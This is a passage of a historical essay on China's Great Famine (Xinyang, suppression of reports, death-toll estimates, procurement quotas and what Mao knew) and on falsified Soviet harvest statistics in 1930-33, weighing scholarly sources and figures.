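The documents that Zhou Xun collected include similar cases from other provinces. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, leaders had party secretaries, brigade heads and accountants beaten and tortured to make them find grain. These men then went home and tortured villagers, and some of the victims starved to death. A commune secretary there announced that "any cadre who does not take part in beating is a rightist". Death rates in his commune ranged from 20 to 50 per cent.

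In Liling county, Hunan, county-level meetings from October 1959 set an example of violence against officials, and the violence grew worse at each lower level. The provincial committee received a report on the violence in June 1960. Across 11 communes, officials had denounced 235 people at a party conference and beaten 120 of them, killing three and seriously injuring 17. The torturers had used more than twenty methods, most of them extremely dangerous.

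In May 1961 the party disclosed that it had wrongly labelled 70 per cent of the 3.65 million officials accused as rightists in 1959–60, or about 2.6 million people. Bernstein infers that many officials must have refused to join in the violence or opposed it in some other way. Some surely did, but the number is weak evidence of how many, since an official could also be labelled for failing to deliver enough grain or because a superior needed someone to blame.

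The searches did bring in grain. In the 1959–60 season the state took 39.7 per cent of the national crop, by Bernstein's figures, and kept 28 per cent after resales to the villages. (His earlier study gives 45.4 per cent for 1959 because it measures the crop after husking.)

### The 1959 harvest in Xinyang

Xinyang, a prefecture of 8.5 million people in south-eastern Henan, was one of the province's main grain producers. It included Suiping county, where the first sputnik yield had come from. Henan had already purged heavily, labelling about 70,000 people rightists in 1957, nearly 13 per cent of the national total. In 1959 a drought cut Xinyang's crop, and the prefecture's leaders responded with the slogan "Big drought, big harvest".

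Zhang Shufan, the prefecture's commissioner and deputy party secretary, was responsible for farming. In early August he called the county leaders together to assess the drought realistically and to plant extra crops against famine. After Lushan the prefectural committee asked each county to forecast its harvest. Nobody wanted to give the lowest figure, and the forecasts added up to 15 million tonnes, more than all of Henan had actually harvested in 1958. When Zhang and some colleagues asked for new figures, the total fell to 7.5 million tonnes and then to 3.6 million.

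Eight of the nine members of the prefecture's standing committee thought a forecast of 3.6 million tonnes very reasonable, since they believed the 1958 crop had been 2.8 million. Zhang expected between 1.5 and 2 million. At a provincial meeting in late August and early September, he reported the committee's figure and then his own. The provincial leaders were dissatisfied and asked Lu Xianwen, the prefecture's first secretary, what was going on in Xinyang. Lu summoned the county secretaries to forecast again. At first none of them spoke. Then one asked whether they had not already reported, and Lu replied that "someone" had taken exception to the projections. Zhang soon lost his post. The harvest was just under 1.63 million tonnes, within his forecast range.

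The table compares the reported and actual harvests with the quotas for Xinyang Prefecture and for Huaidian, a commune in the prefecture's Guangshan County.

| 1959 harvest | Reported (tonnes) | Actual (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Quota as share of reported crop | Quota as share of actual crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinyang prefecture | 3,210,000 | 1,630,000 | 502,000 | 16% | 31% |
| Huaidian commune | 23,050 | 5,955 | 6,000 | 26% | 101% |

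Neither quota looks extreme relative to the reported crops. Yang gives three versions of the prefecture's quota, and the table uses the lowest, which is the 480,000 tonnes set by the province plus about 5 per cent added by the prefecture. Provincial investigators later found that the prefecture, counties and communes had together added more than 20 per cent, which would bring the total to at least 576,000 tonnes, or 35 per cent of the crop. Zhang remembered a quota of 800,000 tonnes, about half the crop.

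Even on the lowest version, once officials had set aside seed and fodder, 82 kilograms of unprocessed grain remained per person for the year, less than five months' supply at the normal consumption of 17.5 kilograms a month. Some 1.8 million labourers on irrigation projects also ate a large share of the grain. By mid-October the prefecture had delivered more than 350,000 tonnes, and 3,751 communal kitchens serving 370,000 people had run out of food.

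Huaidian's quota was larger than its whole crop. Collectors took 5,185 tonnes, 87 per cent of the crop, which left about 21 kilograms for each of the commune's 36,691 members. All the kitchens closed. Liu Wencai, the county party secretary in charge of the search there, flogged more than forty peasants himself, and four of them died. He and the commune's leaders blamed the deaths and the closed kitchens on better-off peasants and class enemies, and they continued the search for eight months. Of the commune's 1,510 officials, 628 took part in beating 3,528 people, of whom 1,194 died during the beatings or afterwards. A third of the commune's population, 12,134 people, died between September 1959 and June 1960. In one village of 45 people, one woman survived.

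### Keeping the famine secret

Lu Xianwen had been rejecting accurate reports since before the harvest. In June 1959 the prefectural committee sent Li Ruiying, the head of its women's federation and Zhang Shufan's wife, to Rooster Mountain commune to report on a project to grow 10,000 jin of rice per mu. During a month there, she learned that the project was a fraud and that the peasants were starving. She wrote to Lu asking for 105 tonnes of grain. Her request contradicted the harvest claims, and Lu refused it and labelled her a right deviationist.

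The official who replaced her reported the same hunger and was labelled a "vacillator". To appease Lu, the commune then hosted a meeting against hoarding, where the "hidden grain" was really rice husks under a thin layer of grain. The committee ordered local officials to silence complaints, stop villagers from leaving and keep the kitchens open. If a kitchen ran out of food and shut, the committee called it "the masses threatening the cadres".

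Officials who might have spoken up knew what had happened to Zhang Fuhong, a party secretary in Guangshan. In the spring of 1959 the county's first secretary, Ma Longshan, had sent him to try out household output quotas as a way to relieve hunger. After Lushan the party condemned such quotas as rightist, and Ma said the idea had been Zhang's. On 11 November Ma opened a meeting against Zhang by kicking him. Other officials beat him at further meetings over the following week, and he died on 19 November. This account of Ma's role comes from the memoirs of Zhang Shufan, whom the same campaign had ruined. By his count, officials held some 12,000 such meetings in the prefecture.

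Jia Xinyuan, the first secretary of Sanpisi, later told provincial investigators that he had known of 100 or 200 people dying in a single day. He had also noticed that only 40 per cent of 200 army recruits met the minimum weight. He set out for the county three times to report what was happening, but each time he turned back for fear of being labelled a rightist, and he went on to run the search for hidden grain.

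Ordinary people posted letters begging for help, but Xinyang's post office confiscated 1,200 of them, as Michigan Public (2012) reported from Yang's research. *Tombstone* describes how the police in Guangshan hunted for the author of an anonymous letter to Beijing about the deaths. A counter clerk recalled that a pockmarked woman had posted it, so the police rounded up and questioned every pockmarked woman in the area. The author in fact worked in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and had written the letter after visiting her home village.

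The Central Committee had declared anyone who left the countryside a vagrant, and local officials beat thousands of people to death to enforce the ban, according to Ian Johnson's review of *Tombstone* in ChinaFile. Police controlled the railway stations, and only party members drove the long-distance buses. A reporter for the state news agency, Xinhua, rode one of these buses and saw one corpse after another in the roadside ditches, but none of the passengers dared to mention them. Xinhua also produced confidential reports for the leadership, but he did not dare to write one because he had seen people ruined for telling the truth.

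Officials outside Xinyang also intercepted letters. In six of the cases in Zhou Xun's collection, investigators found that local authorities had opened and withheld letters to Mao, the Central Committee or the provincial leadership. A county secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to hold back 100 letters. In one of them, a propaganda department official told Mao about the inflated output figures and mass starvation. He was publicly humiliated and then put to hard labour. In a Sichuan village whose brigade secretary had confiscated all the rations, a man pleaded with "higher authorities" to "save our lives". The secretary found out who he was, forged evidence against him and had him savagely beaten. In Shizhu some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints, and investigators later judged the villagers' letters "fairly accurate".

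### The report of October 1960 and the search for culprits

Beijing began to investigate in February 1960, when it sent two department heads from its supervision committee to Xinyang. In May they concluded that 700,000 people had died "abnormal deaths", as O'Neill recounts in *Xinyang was not the only place*. Henan's first secretary later admitted to more than a million deaths. Mao received a frank report in October, and Bernstein writes that the news deeply shocked him. Within a month, Scott writes, teams of investigators had gone out to the provinces to document the death toll.

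Bernstein writes that hunger and violence killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, or 14 per cent of its population. Yang gives at least a million deaths, or one in eight people. The death counts are close, but 1.05 million is only about 12 per cent of the 8.5 million population Yang gives, so the percentages may cover different areas. Yang counts eighteen counties in the prefecture, whereas O'Neill, in *The politics of death*, places the million deaths in fifteen. Militiamen beat 67,000 of the victims to death, according to Dikötter's book as summarised in ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*.

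Mao blamed enemies at the lowest levels of the system. O'Neill quotes him as writing, "Bad people took power, grain output fell and food was insufficient." Mao believed that the revolution against the landlords was incomplete in such places and that feudal forces were sabotaging socialism. Johnson adds that he singled out landlords' daughters, who had supposedly married party officials and corrupted them. On 31 December 1960 the party's Central South Bureau passed Mao's comments on Xinyang to the officials under it.

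A team under a senior party leader went to Xinyang and concluded that local officials had failed to follow Beijing's orders. Johnson objects that the officials had starved the prefecture by following those orders. Johnson is right about the grain deliveries and the campaign against rightists, but no order from Beijing explains the husks at Rooster Mountain or the hunt for the letter-writer. The authorities arrested and beat several thousand people and killed hundreds.

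Lu Xianwen stayed in his post at first, and in September 1963 a court sentenced him to three years for dereliction of duty. Wu Zhipu, who had led Henan through the Great Leap, lost the province's top post in 1961. Lu said in 1993 that the provincial government had kept the punishments light to protect itself.

The choice of culprits also shaped the evidence that historians use. About two-thirds of the 121 documents in Zhou Xun's collection date from 1961 and 1962, when Mao had ordered investigations into what officials from the county down to the village had done. Investigators therefore recorded in detail who had beaten whom, but wrote little about the provincial first secretaries who had promoted the campaign against rightists and pressed for the grain.

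Shortly before he died, in 1993, Lu dictated an 18,000-character defence of his conduct to his daughter. He objected to the name "Xinyang incident" because people had starved in many places in the spring of 1960. Death rates support him on that point. In 1960 the national rate was 25.4 per thousand, up from 10.8 in 1957, and it reached 52.3 in Guizhou, 54 in Sichuan and 68.6 in Anhui.

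## How far false reports caused the famine, and what Mao knew

### How many people died

The official death rate was 14.6 per thousand higher in 1960 than in 1957. In a population of about 650 million, that means roughly 9.5 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year) in 1960. Fan and colleagues treat the average rate of 1955–57 as normal and estimate 4.1 million excess deaths in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. Their total of just over 16 million is at the bottom of the published range.

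Before Dikötter's book appeared, specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million famine deaths, according to *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), Ó Gráda's review of the book. The highest of those estimates is from Cao Shuji, who used gazetteers, the official histories that Chinese counties publish. Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million deaths, Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao gives 38 million, and Dikötter estimates at least 45 million.

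Much of the disagreement over the death toll is about how many people would have died without a famine. Each additional death per thousand in the assumed normal annual rate lowers the four-year toll by 2.6 million. Dikötter assumes a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate just after the revolution was probably about 25 and the government could hardly have cut it so far in less than a decade. Assuming a rate of 15 would lower Dikötter's toll by 13 million.

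A 1982 national fertility survey also showed that officials had failed to record many infant deaths (Bramall 2011, *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*). The famine prevented many births, and some of those babies would have died even in a normal year. Bramall doubts that scholars will ever agree on a death toll, which is conventionally put at about 30 million.

Dikötter reached his figure by raising Cao's 32.5 million by about half, because party archives recorded more deaths than the gazetteers did. He trusts the archives because, he argues, officials had nothing to gain by declaring extra deaths. Bramall replies that an official who exaggerated deaths could hope for a lower grain quota.

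### Why the harvest fell

Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang report in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005) that grain output fell by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959, while the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent. Using provincial data, they estimated how land, labour, other inputs, the weather and the food available to farm workers affected output. They attribute 61 per cent of the fall in output to two policies. Moving workers and resources out of farming accounts for about 33 points, and procurement that left peasants too hungry to work properly accounts for about 28.

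The second effect carried over from one year to the next. Peasants who had lost too much of the 1958 crop were weaker when they planted and weeded in 1959. They harvested less, and the next quota took a larger share of the harvest.

False reports encouraged both policies, but Li and Yang measure the effect of the policies, whatever led the leaders to adopt them. Workers had begun to leave the farms before the first claims of record harvests, so the 61 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the harvest loss caused by false reports than to an estimate of it.

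The Chinese government long blamed the weather for the famine. Provincial averages can hide bad weather, because floods in one part of a province cancel out drought in another. This is why Sichuan's total rainfall for 1958–61 looks nearly normal. Bramall used records from individual weather stations instead and found that drought explains about 20 per cent of the fall in the province's output in 1959, and about 10 per cent in each of the next two years. The weather's effect on the whole country is less settled. Bramall and Ó Gráda both cite the economist Y. Y. Kueh on the poor harvests of 1960 and 1961, but Bramall reports that Kueh blamed the weather for barely a fifth of the fall, while Ó Gráda reports that he blamed it for most of the fall.

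### Quotas that did not fall with the harvest

In *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng and colleagues find that even with a smaller harvest, villages kept enough food, on average, to avoid a severe famine if everybody had shared it equally. They also find that more people died in regions that grew more food per head, a pattern that appears only in the famine years. They explain both findings by the way the state set quotas. It took a larger share from productive regions, based the quota on the expected harvest, and did not reduce it when the real harvest fell short.

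An invented example shows how this could starve people on the better farmland. Suppose the state wants to leave every villager 200 kilograms of grain and take the rest. It expects 400 kilograms per head in a rich district and 250 in a poor one, so it sets quotas of 200 and 50. Both harvests then come in 15 per cent short. The rich district grows 340 kilograms per head and keeps 140, while the poor one grows 212.5 and keeps 162.5. If officials in both districts had overstated the expected harvest by a tenth, villagers would have kept 100 kilograms each in the rich district and 137.5 in the poor one.

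In this account, false reports make a famine worse but are not necessary for one, since planners could have overestimated the harvest by relying on old figures. Meng and colleagues call the quota system an important contributor to the deaths. Kasahara and Li (2017), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, use county death rates for 1955–63 to estimate the effect of procurement. Their early estimate implies that the rise in procurement rates between 1957 and 1959 caused about 60 per cent of the excess deaths. The version published in 2020 estimates that deaths in 1960 would have been 27 per cent lower under the 1957 procurement policy. The two calculations may not cover the same years, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

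Fan and colleagues object that quotas had not been rigid before. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, procurement in Hubei fell from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes, and the province, normally a grain exporter, received 0.45 million tonnes from outside. Provinces that flooded in 1956 also got relief. From 1954 to 1962, procurement followed changes in output in every year except 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues conclude that the centre had stopped hearing about bad harvests. But since 1958 the centre had also fixed each province's net deliveries based on 1957 levels. That rule could have caused some of the rigidity of 1959 and 1960 even if Beijing had known the true harvest.

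### Ambition and fear among officials

Quotas also depended on how hard provincial and county leaders pushed. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that ambition explained much of the difference between provinces. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee and others were alternates, a lower rank. Alternates could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater privileges, while full members had little chance of rising to the Politburo. They found that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher, and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen concluded that rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

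The American Political Science Review, which published the study, warned in an expression of concern (2023) that the article may contain wrongly reported models and wrongly calculated indicators that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the calculation.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared only leaders who ranked just above and just below the line dividing full members from alternates. Near the line, the difference in procurement was three times as large as the average difference between the two groups. Kung suggests that Mao promoted a few radical full members of lower rank shortly before the Leap to show the others that zeal would be rewarded. That fits the rise of Ke Qingshi and Li Jingquan in 1958. The journal's notice refers readers to Kung's article for a discussion of the earlier errors, and to a critique by Dali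 Yang and others. It remains plausible that ambition raised procurement, but the 16.83 per cent figure is unreliable.

The evidence on fear is clearer. For *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (2025), Ning He and Wenbing Wu collected figures from gazetteers on how many people the authorities had labelled rightists in 1957–58 in 1,389 counties. The average was 180 per county. They then looked at which counties were left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per head after procurement, roughly the lowest ration the state allowed an inactive adult in a city. A county with 226 people labelled rightists, the upper quartile, was 11 percentage points more likely to fall below that level than a county with 55, the lower quartile. Its expected death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the other county.

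Counties with more victims were also more likely to appear in the People's Daily with a record yield, although the statistical evidence for this link is weaker. The 1950–53 campaign against counter-revolutionaries and the 1951–52 anti-corruption drive had no such effects. Those campaigns had nothing to do with grain policy, whereas in 1957 an official could be labelled a rightist for criticising it.

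Counties where officials were more afraid may have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the line that divided Communist from Nationalist territory in the civil war. Just south of the line, where the Communists arrived later, the anti-rightist campaign had nearly twice as many victims, and the death rate in 1960 was about a fifth higher. The two sides were otherwise much alike. Still, officials in newly taken counties might have had other reasons to prove their loyalty, such as a past in the Nationalist administration.

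A rise from 26 to 28 deaths per thousand is small relative to the famine as a whole. But a comparison between counties can detect only the effects of differences in fear. If the fall of Peng Dehuai frightened officials equally everywhere, the comparison would not show any of the effect.

### Relief from the provinces and from Beijing

False reports could also have caused deaths by delaying relief. Fan and colleagues test this with grain records for 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to the villages. Fan and colleagues reason that provincial officials must have known about the famine if they sold more grain back where it was worse, and that Beijing probably did not know if it went on taking grain from the same provinces.

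Their estimates show how each flow changed for every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below its average for 1955–57.

| Year | Change in grain taken out by the centre (tonnes) | Extra grain sold back to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |
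| 1962 | −18 | 0 |

Fan and colleagues repeat the analysis using three measures of deaths and missing births instead of the harvest. Fourteen of their sixteen estimates for 1959 and 1960 show that the worst-hit provinces sold significantly more grain back to their villages. So provincial officials knew about the famine, and many of them responded. But they returned less grain for each tonne lost than the state had after the floods of 1954 and 1956. They had to hide what they were doing, and the central government was still taking its share of the grain.

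The conclusion about Beijing is less secure. It depends on the assumption that leaders who knew of a famine would have taken less grain out of the stricken provinces. Fan and colleagues support this assumption with the centre's response to hardship in 1954 and 1956, but that response is clear only when they measure hardship by lost output. When they use official death rates, they find no significant response in those years. In 1959 the centre took more grain from provinces with higher death rates. They take this as a sign that the centre did not know about the famine, but people may also have died because the state had taken their grain.

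By May 1960, investigators from Beijing had counted 700,000 deaths in Xinyang. According to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, Mao had expressed concern about abnormal deaths that spring but did not apply enough pressure to stop them. The central leadership therefore knew of at least one catastrophe, yet the provinces that suffered most got no significant relief that year. Much of the grain may already have left those provinces by May, but the lack of relief does not prove that the leadership was unaware of the famine.

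The government may instead have known of hunger in the villages and fed the cities first. In Sichuan in 1959, city people had 350 kilograms of grain per head and villagers 133. According to Ó Gráda, the urban death rate in Anhui rose by 260 per cent during the famine, while the rural rate rose almost eightfold. A government that put cities first would have taken grain from the same provinces as one that believed in a record harvest, so the transfers alone can't show which explanation is right.

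Fan and colleagues released their study in 2016 as a working paper marked preliminary, and it still stands in that form.

### Grain exports during the famine

After record grain exports in 1959, China exported 2.7 million tonnes in 1960, when the famine was at its worst, and imported only 66,300 tonnes. In 1961 it imported 5.8 million tonnes and exported 1.4 million. The 6.9 million tonnes exported in 1959 and 1960 would have fed about 34 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each, which Bramall takes as subsistence. The number of people would be lower if the export figures count unhusked grain. State granaries held another 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

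Kasahara and Li estimate that exports caused 12 per cent of the excess deaths, a fifth as many as higher procurement did. Their estimate comes from comparing counties that specialised in the crops China exported with counties that grew other crops.

Fan and colleagues argue that the exports make sense only if the leaders did not know about the famine. World grain prices had not risen enough to tempt them, and China had no serious trade deficit to cover. But China's foreign reserves were only about 100 million dollars, and it paid for its imports with its exports. Without grain exports, Beijing would have had to import less machinery or borrow abroad. Leaders determined to industrialise might have refused to do either, even if they had known that villagers were starving.

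### What Mao knew

Mao knew that some people were starving. Bernstein notes that Mao expressed real concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan in October 1958, and worried in the spring of 1959 about 25.2 million people at risk. Mao also knew that officials exaggerated their harvests. The dispute is mainly about whether he knew in the year after Lushan that millions were dying, and how much it matters if he did not.

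Bernstein argued in 2006 that Mao should have known, because he had already seen how the first phase of the Great Leap had harmed the peasants. Bernstein calls Mao's revival of the same policies after Lushan wilful. This explanation does not depend on which reports reached Mao in the winter of 1959–60. It also fits his shock at the news from Xinyang, since he could still have been surprised if he had stopped asking what was happening. It is less useful for explaining why other leaders let the procurement go ahead, including Liu Shaoqi and Zhou Enlai, who had shared some of Peng's doubts.

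Other historians think Mao knew more, largely because of another remark from the Shanghai conference of 25 March 1959. According to the record, he said that sharing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap, and that he would rather "let half the people die" so that the rest had enough food. Dikötter's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* treats this as evidence that Mao was indifferent to deaths he knew about, and states that he received many reports on conditions in the countryside and still pressed for more grain.

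Bernstein reads the remark as hyperbole, like Mao's casual talk of losing half the population in a nuclear war. He points out that Mao did not accept mass death when he heard of actual cases, for instance in Yunnan. Anthony Garnaut argues in *Hard Facts and Half-Truths* (2013) that Mao was talking about industry, not food. In his reading, Mao was urging planners to cut the number of large industrial projects by about half, and the "people" who should die were projects. On either reading, the remark is weak evidence that Mao planned or accepted a famine.

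Mao's remark may still have done harm. Soon afterwards a poster in Jining, in Shandong, declared that "Chairman Mao has given orders to let half the population starve to death". In 1961 the party committee of Wanxian prefecture, in Sichuan, quoted a commune secretary as saying "A few dead is nothing" and that many had died in the Soviet Union too. In his commune 14.5 per cent of the people had died. Bernstein thinks Mao's words may well have encouraged such men, though there is no evidence that this secretary had heard them.

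Fan and colleagues argue the opposite, that Mao did not know how bad the famine was. They say he had strong reasons to prevent one, because peasants were the party's base and famines had helped to bring down earlier dynasties. The deaths did damage him, and at the conference of 7,000 officials in 1962 he faced unprecedented criticism. He also reversed most of his policies once he accepted the facts. Their account explains the sudden change in early 1961 better than the others. Ó Gráda finds some support for it in Dikötter's own narrative, which can plausibly be read to mean that Beijing was slow to grasp the scale of the disaster.

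But the argument from Mao's interests shows only that he had good reason to find out. Fan and colleagues also cite the cut in the area sown with grain in 1959, which they think only optimism could explain. By April of that year, though, Mao was asking for more land under grain, and the area fell anyway. They also report that a few local officials told Beijing about grain shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they falsely reported that it was under control, while the famine was getting worse. Beijing seems not to have checked the later report.

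In the autumn of 1959, Mao could have checked the reports by methods that he and Liu Shaoqi used later. After the news from Xinyang, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Liu learned how inflated the harvest figures were by spending two months in his native Hunan in early 1961. Officials deceived Mao about the size of the harvest and the number of deaths, but he had punished people who tried to correct the false reports, and he did not look for himself until very late.

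### Local officials in Sichuan

Bramall thinks historians have concentrated too much on Mao. He gives central policy and Sichuan's first secretary, Li Jingquan, a large share of the blame. In 1959 Sichuan cut its grain area by 15 per cent, against 9 per cent nationally, and it sent out more grain than any other province every year from 1957 to 1961. One county, Shifang, sent away 44,000 tonnes of its 95,000-tonne crop in 1959, including 30,000 tonnes to the Soviet Union.

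Yet death rates differed widely among Sichuan's counties, which all had the same first secretary. In Pi county, near the provincial capital Chengdu, the rate rose from 12 per thousand in 1956 to 175 in 1960. In nearby Shuangliu, it started at the same level but never exceeded 37. Both counties lay on the same fertile plain, close to the new railway. Bramall argues that if orders from above had decided everything, deaths would have been highest in rich, accessible counties and lowest in remote ones. He finds that the variation was essentially random and concludes that local officials' choices were decisive. Mao had visited Pi county in March 1958, and the compilers of its official history blame the radicalism of its leaders.

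This explains why neighbouring counties fared so differently, which accounts centred on Mao do not, but it cannot explain why Sichuan's rural death rate rose from 12 to 54 per thousand. A random pattern might also come from causes that Bramall did not measure, such as unequal quotas or labour drafts. His figures limit how much of the famine can be blamed on procurement, because the 1959 harvest was itself too small. If the state had taken only the same share of that harvest as in 1957, villagers would have had 155 kilograms of grain per head instead of 133, but they needed about 200.

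Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes that the failure of the Great Leap was "quickly evident and purposefully ignored". Her published collection, *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, supports this best for the provinces and counties. Only seven of its 121 documents came directly from the central authorities, so it contains little about what reached Mao. Historians may not be able to add much soon, because many of the archives that Zhou and Dikötter used have since closed again, according to the collection's entry in the China Unofficial Archives, an online library. Ning He and Wenbing Wu (2025) had to rely on published gazetteers, and for about a third of the counties they studied, they could not find how many people were purged.

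## Stalin's harvest figures and the census of 1937

In 1958 Chinese officials inflated the harvest figures they sent to Beijing, but Soviet officials in the early 1930s had more reason to understate theirs. The state took a share of the harvest it believed had been produced, so a farm or district that reported a large crop lost more of it. The pressure for high figures came from Moscow. Stalin and his colleagues announced harvests larger than the farms had produced, suspected that anyone who gave a lower estimate was hiding grain, and later had leading statisticians shot.

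### Harvest estimates before and during the famine

Statisticians have to estimate a peasant country's total harvest from samples, local expert opinion and household budgets, because farmers eat much of the grain or feed it to their animals. In the 1920s Soviet statisticians also corrected farmers' reports upwards, because peasants understated their crops to avoid tax. Gosplan, the state planning agency, wanted large corrections and got them over the objections of the Central Statistical Administration.

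From 1929 the grain collectors, backed by the Politburo, pushed the estimates higher still. Davies and Wheatcroft (2004), in *The Years of Hunger*, a history of Soviet farming in 1931–33 based on the archives, find that every year officials issued a high estimate in summer and used it throughout the collection campaign to justify the amount they were taking. Afterwards they lowered it so that the next harvest would not look poor by comparison, but the final figure was still too high. In September 1929 Stalin's close colleague Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the influence of defeated socialist parties on grain statistics. A month later the economist Groman, the leading critic of the high estimates, lost all influence.

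The table compares the official figures with Davies and Wheatcroft's own estimates, in millions of tonnes.

| Harvest | Early official estimate | Final official figure | Davies and Wheatcroft | Grain collected by the state | Collected, as share of early estimate | Collected, as share of Davies and Wheatcroft's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 88 | 83.5 | 73–77 | 22.1 | 25% | 29–30% |
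| 1931 | 78 | 69.5 | 57–65 | 22.8 | 29% | 35–40% |
| 1932 | 76–78 | 69.9 | 55–60 | 18.5 | 24% | 31–34% |
| 1933 | 100 | 89.8 | 70–77 | 22.7 | 23% | 29–32% |

Collections took the largest share in 1931, when drought had ruined crops in the Volga region, the Urals and Siberia. The early estimate for that year was already lower than the planners' first expectation of more than 98 million tonnes.

In September 1932, while the state was still collecting grain, the statistical office and the agriculture commissariat cut their estimates of the 1932 harvest to between 67 and 71 million tonnes. Davies and Wheatcroft take this as a sign of alarm among officials who knew the facts. The Politburo reluctantly lowered its collection plan by about 4 million tonnes between August and January. By the summer of 1933, internal estimates of the harvest had fallen to 60–65 million tonnes. On 23 September, the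 Politburo, with Stalin's backing, nevertheless set the figure at 69.87 million tonnes, slightly above the 69.48 million recorded for 1931.

### The dispute over the 1932 harvest

Historians agree that the official harvest figure for 1932 is at least 10 million tonnes too high, but disagree about the true one. Tauger (2001), in *Natural Disaster and Human Actions in the Soviet Famine of 1931-1933*, puts the harvest at 50–55 million tonnes and thinks even that may be too high. His evidence is the collective farms' annual reports, which the farms wrote after the state had taken its grain, when a low figure could no longer win them a smaller quota. About 40 per cent of collective farms reported, and their average yield was 5.4 centners per hectare (a centner is 100 kilograms), against an official 6.8. In Ukraine the farms reported 5.1, against an official 8.

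Davies and Wheatcroft accept the farms' reports but object that too many came from regions with poor harvests. In the North Caucasus, where the yield was 3.9 centners per hectare, 87 per cent of farms reported, compared with only 22 per cent around Moscow, where it was 8.5. They weighted each region by its sown area, which raised the average to 5.8 centners, and then raised it to 6.0 to allow for better yields outside the collective farms. On the official 99.7 million hectares, that gives 59.8 million tonnes. They reduced this to 55–57 million because the official area was probably too large as well.

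Davies and Wheatcroft's first edition had given a yield of 6.2. In *Mark Tauger's findings about the 1932 Soviet grain harvest*, Tauger traced the error to Western Siberia, which they had credited with 30 million sown hectares instead of 4.4 million. Wheatcroft apologised, and the 2009 edition has the corrected figure. The two sides' harvest estimates now differ by only a few million tonnes, but they still disagree about what caused the famine. Tauger considers natural disaster a primary cause. Davies and Wheatcroft also blame the weather, but give more weight to the government, which had forced peasants into collective farms, taken the grain that fed their horses, and made them sow fields that needed to lie fallow.

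### A new way to measure the crop

In December 1932 the government took harvest estimates away from local officials and set up a new commission under Valerian Osinsky, whom the Politburo had criticised in a resolution days before. The central commission had 282 local commissions and more than 10,000 observation points. The chairs of the local commissions had to bring criminal charges against anyone who gave false data on yields.

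Inspectors went into the fields when the grain was ripest. They laid a one-metre square frame over the standing crop, cut the ears inside it with a sickle, separated the grain by hand and weighed it. They calculated the field's biological yield from several such samples.

A sample of this kind can be accurate, and Tauger points out that other countries also estimated crops before harvest. But the commission allowed too little for harvest losses. Osinsky accepted that no farm could bring in the whole crop, yet the commission deducted only about a tenth and called the result the "normal economic harvest".

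Stalin also pressured the people who measured the harvest. On 20 June 1933, the second morning of a conference of Osinsky's regional officials, Pravda printed on its front page a telegram from Molotov and Stalin to the leaders of Odessa region. Molotov and Stalin accused the managers of the Odessa Grain Trust, which ran state farms, of deliberately lowering their harvest estimate to escape grain deliveries, and called for their prosecution as thieves of state property. Under a law of August 1932, such theft was punishable by death. Within three days the region had dismissed the trust's director and his deputies and expelled them from the party.

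In the next round of estimates, yields rose by 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the region. In its official report, the commission attributed the increase to greater honesty, claiming that the first forecasts had understated the crop. Some of the increase may have been real, since Ukraine's leaders told Stalin in July that the crop there had improved remarkably in two weeks. But the farms' own later reports were close to the higher forecasts made in July, well below what the commission went on to claim.

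Osinsky wanted to wait at least a month after threshing before estimating the harvest, because any earlier estimate would be "highly subjective". Mikhail Chernov, who represented the grain collectors on the commission, wanted a yield for each area at the start of the collection campaign, one that "no organisation could quarrel with". Osinsky lost the vote three to one.

### The 1933 harvest in figures

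In August the commission put the harvest at about 100 million tonnes. Gosplan and the agriculture commissariat thought this too high. In October the government approved lower yields, which gave a total of 89.8 million tonnes, including two minor crops. The collective farms' annual reports, which officials compiled later and kept secret, imply about 68 million.

For the main grain regions, the approved yields compare with the farm reports as follows, in centners per hectare.

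| Region | Approved yield, October 1933 | Yield in farm reports | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Volga | 5.6 | 3.4 | 66% |
| North Caucasus | 9.1 | 6.2 | 47% |
| Central Black Earth | 9.3 | 6.5 | 43% |
| Ukraine | 11.2 | 8.1 | 39% |
| Central Volga | 6.9 | 5.2 | 34% |
| Soviet Union | 8.8 | 6.6 | 34% |

The figures for the first two regions are not fully comparable, because the farm reports cover only part of each.

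The state collected 22.7 million tonnes from this harvest, which was a quarter of the official crop but a third of the crop that farms reported. That left 67 million tonnes in the countryside for food, seed and fodder by the official figure, but only 45 million by the farm reports.

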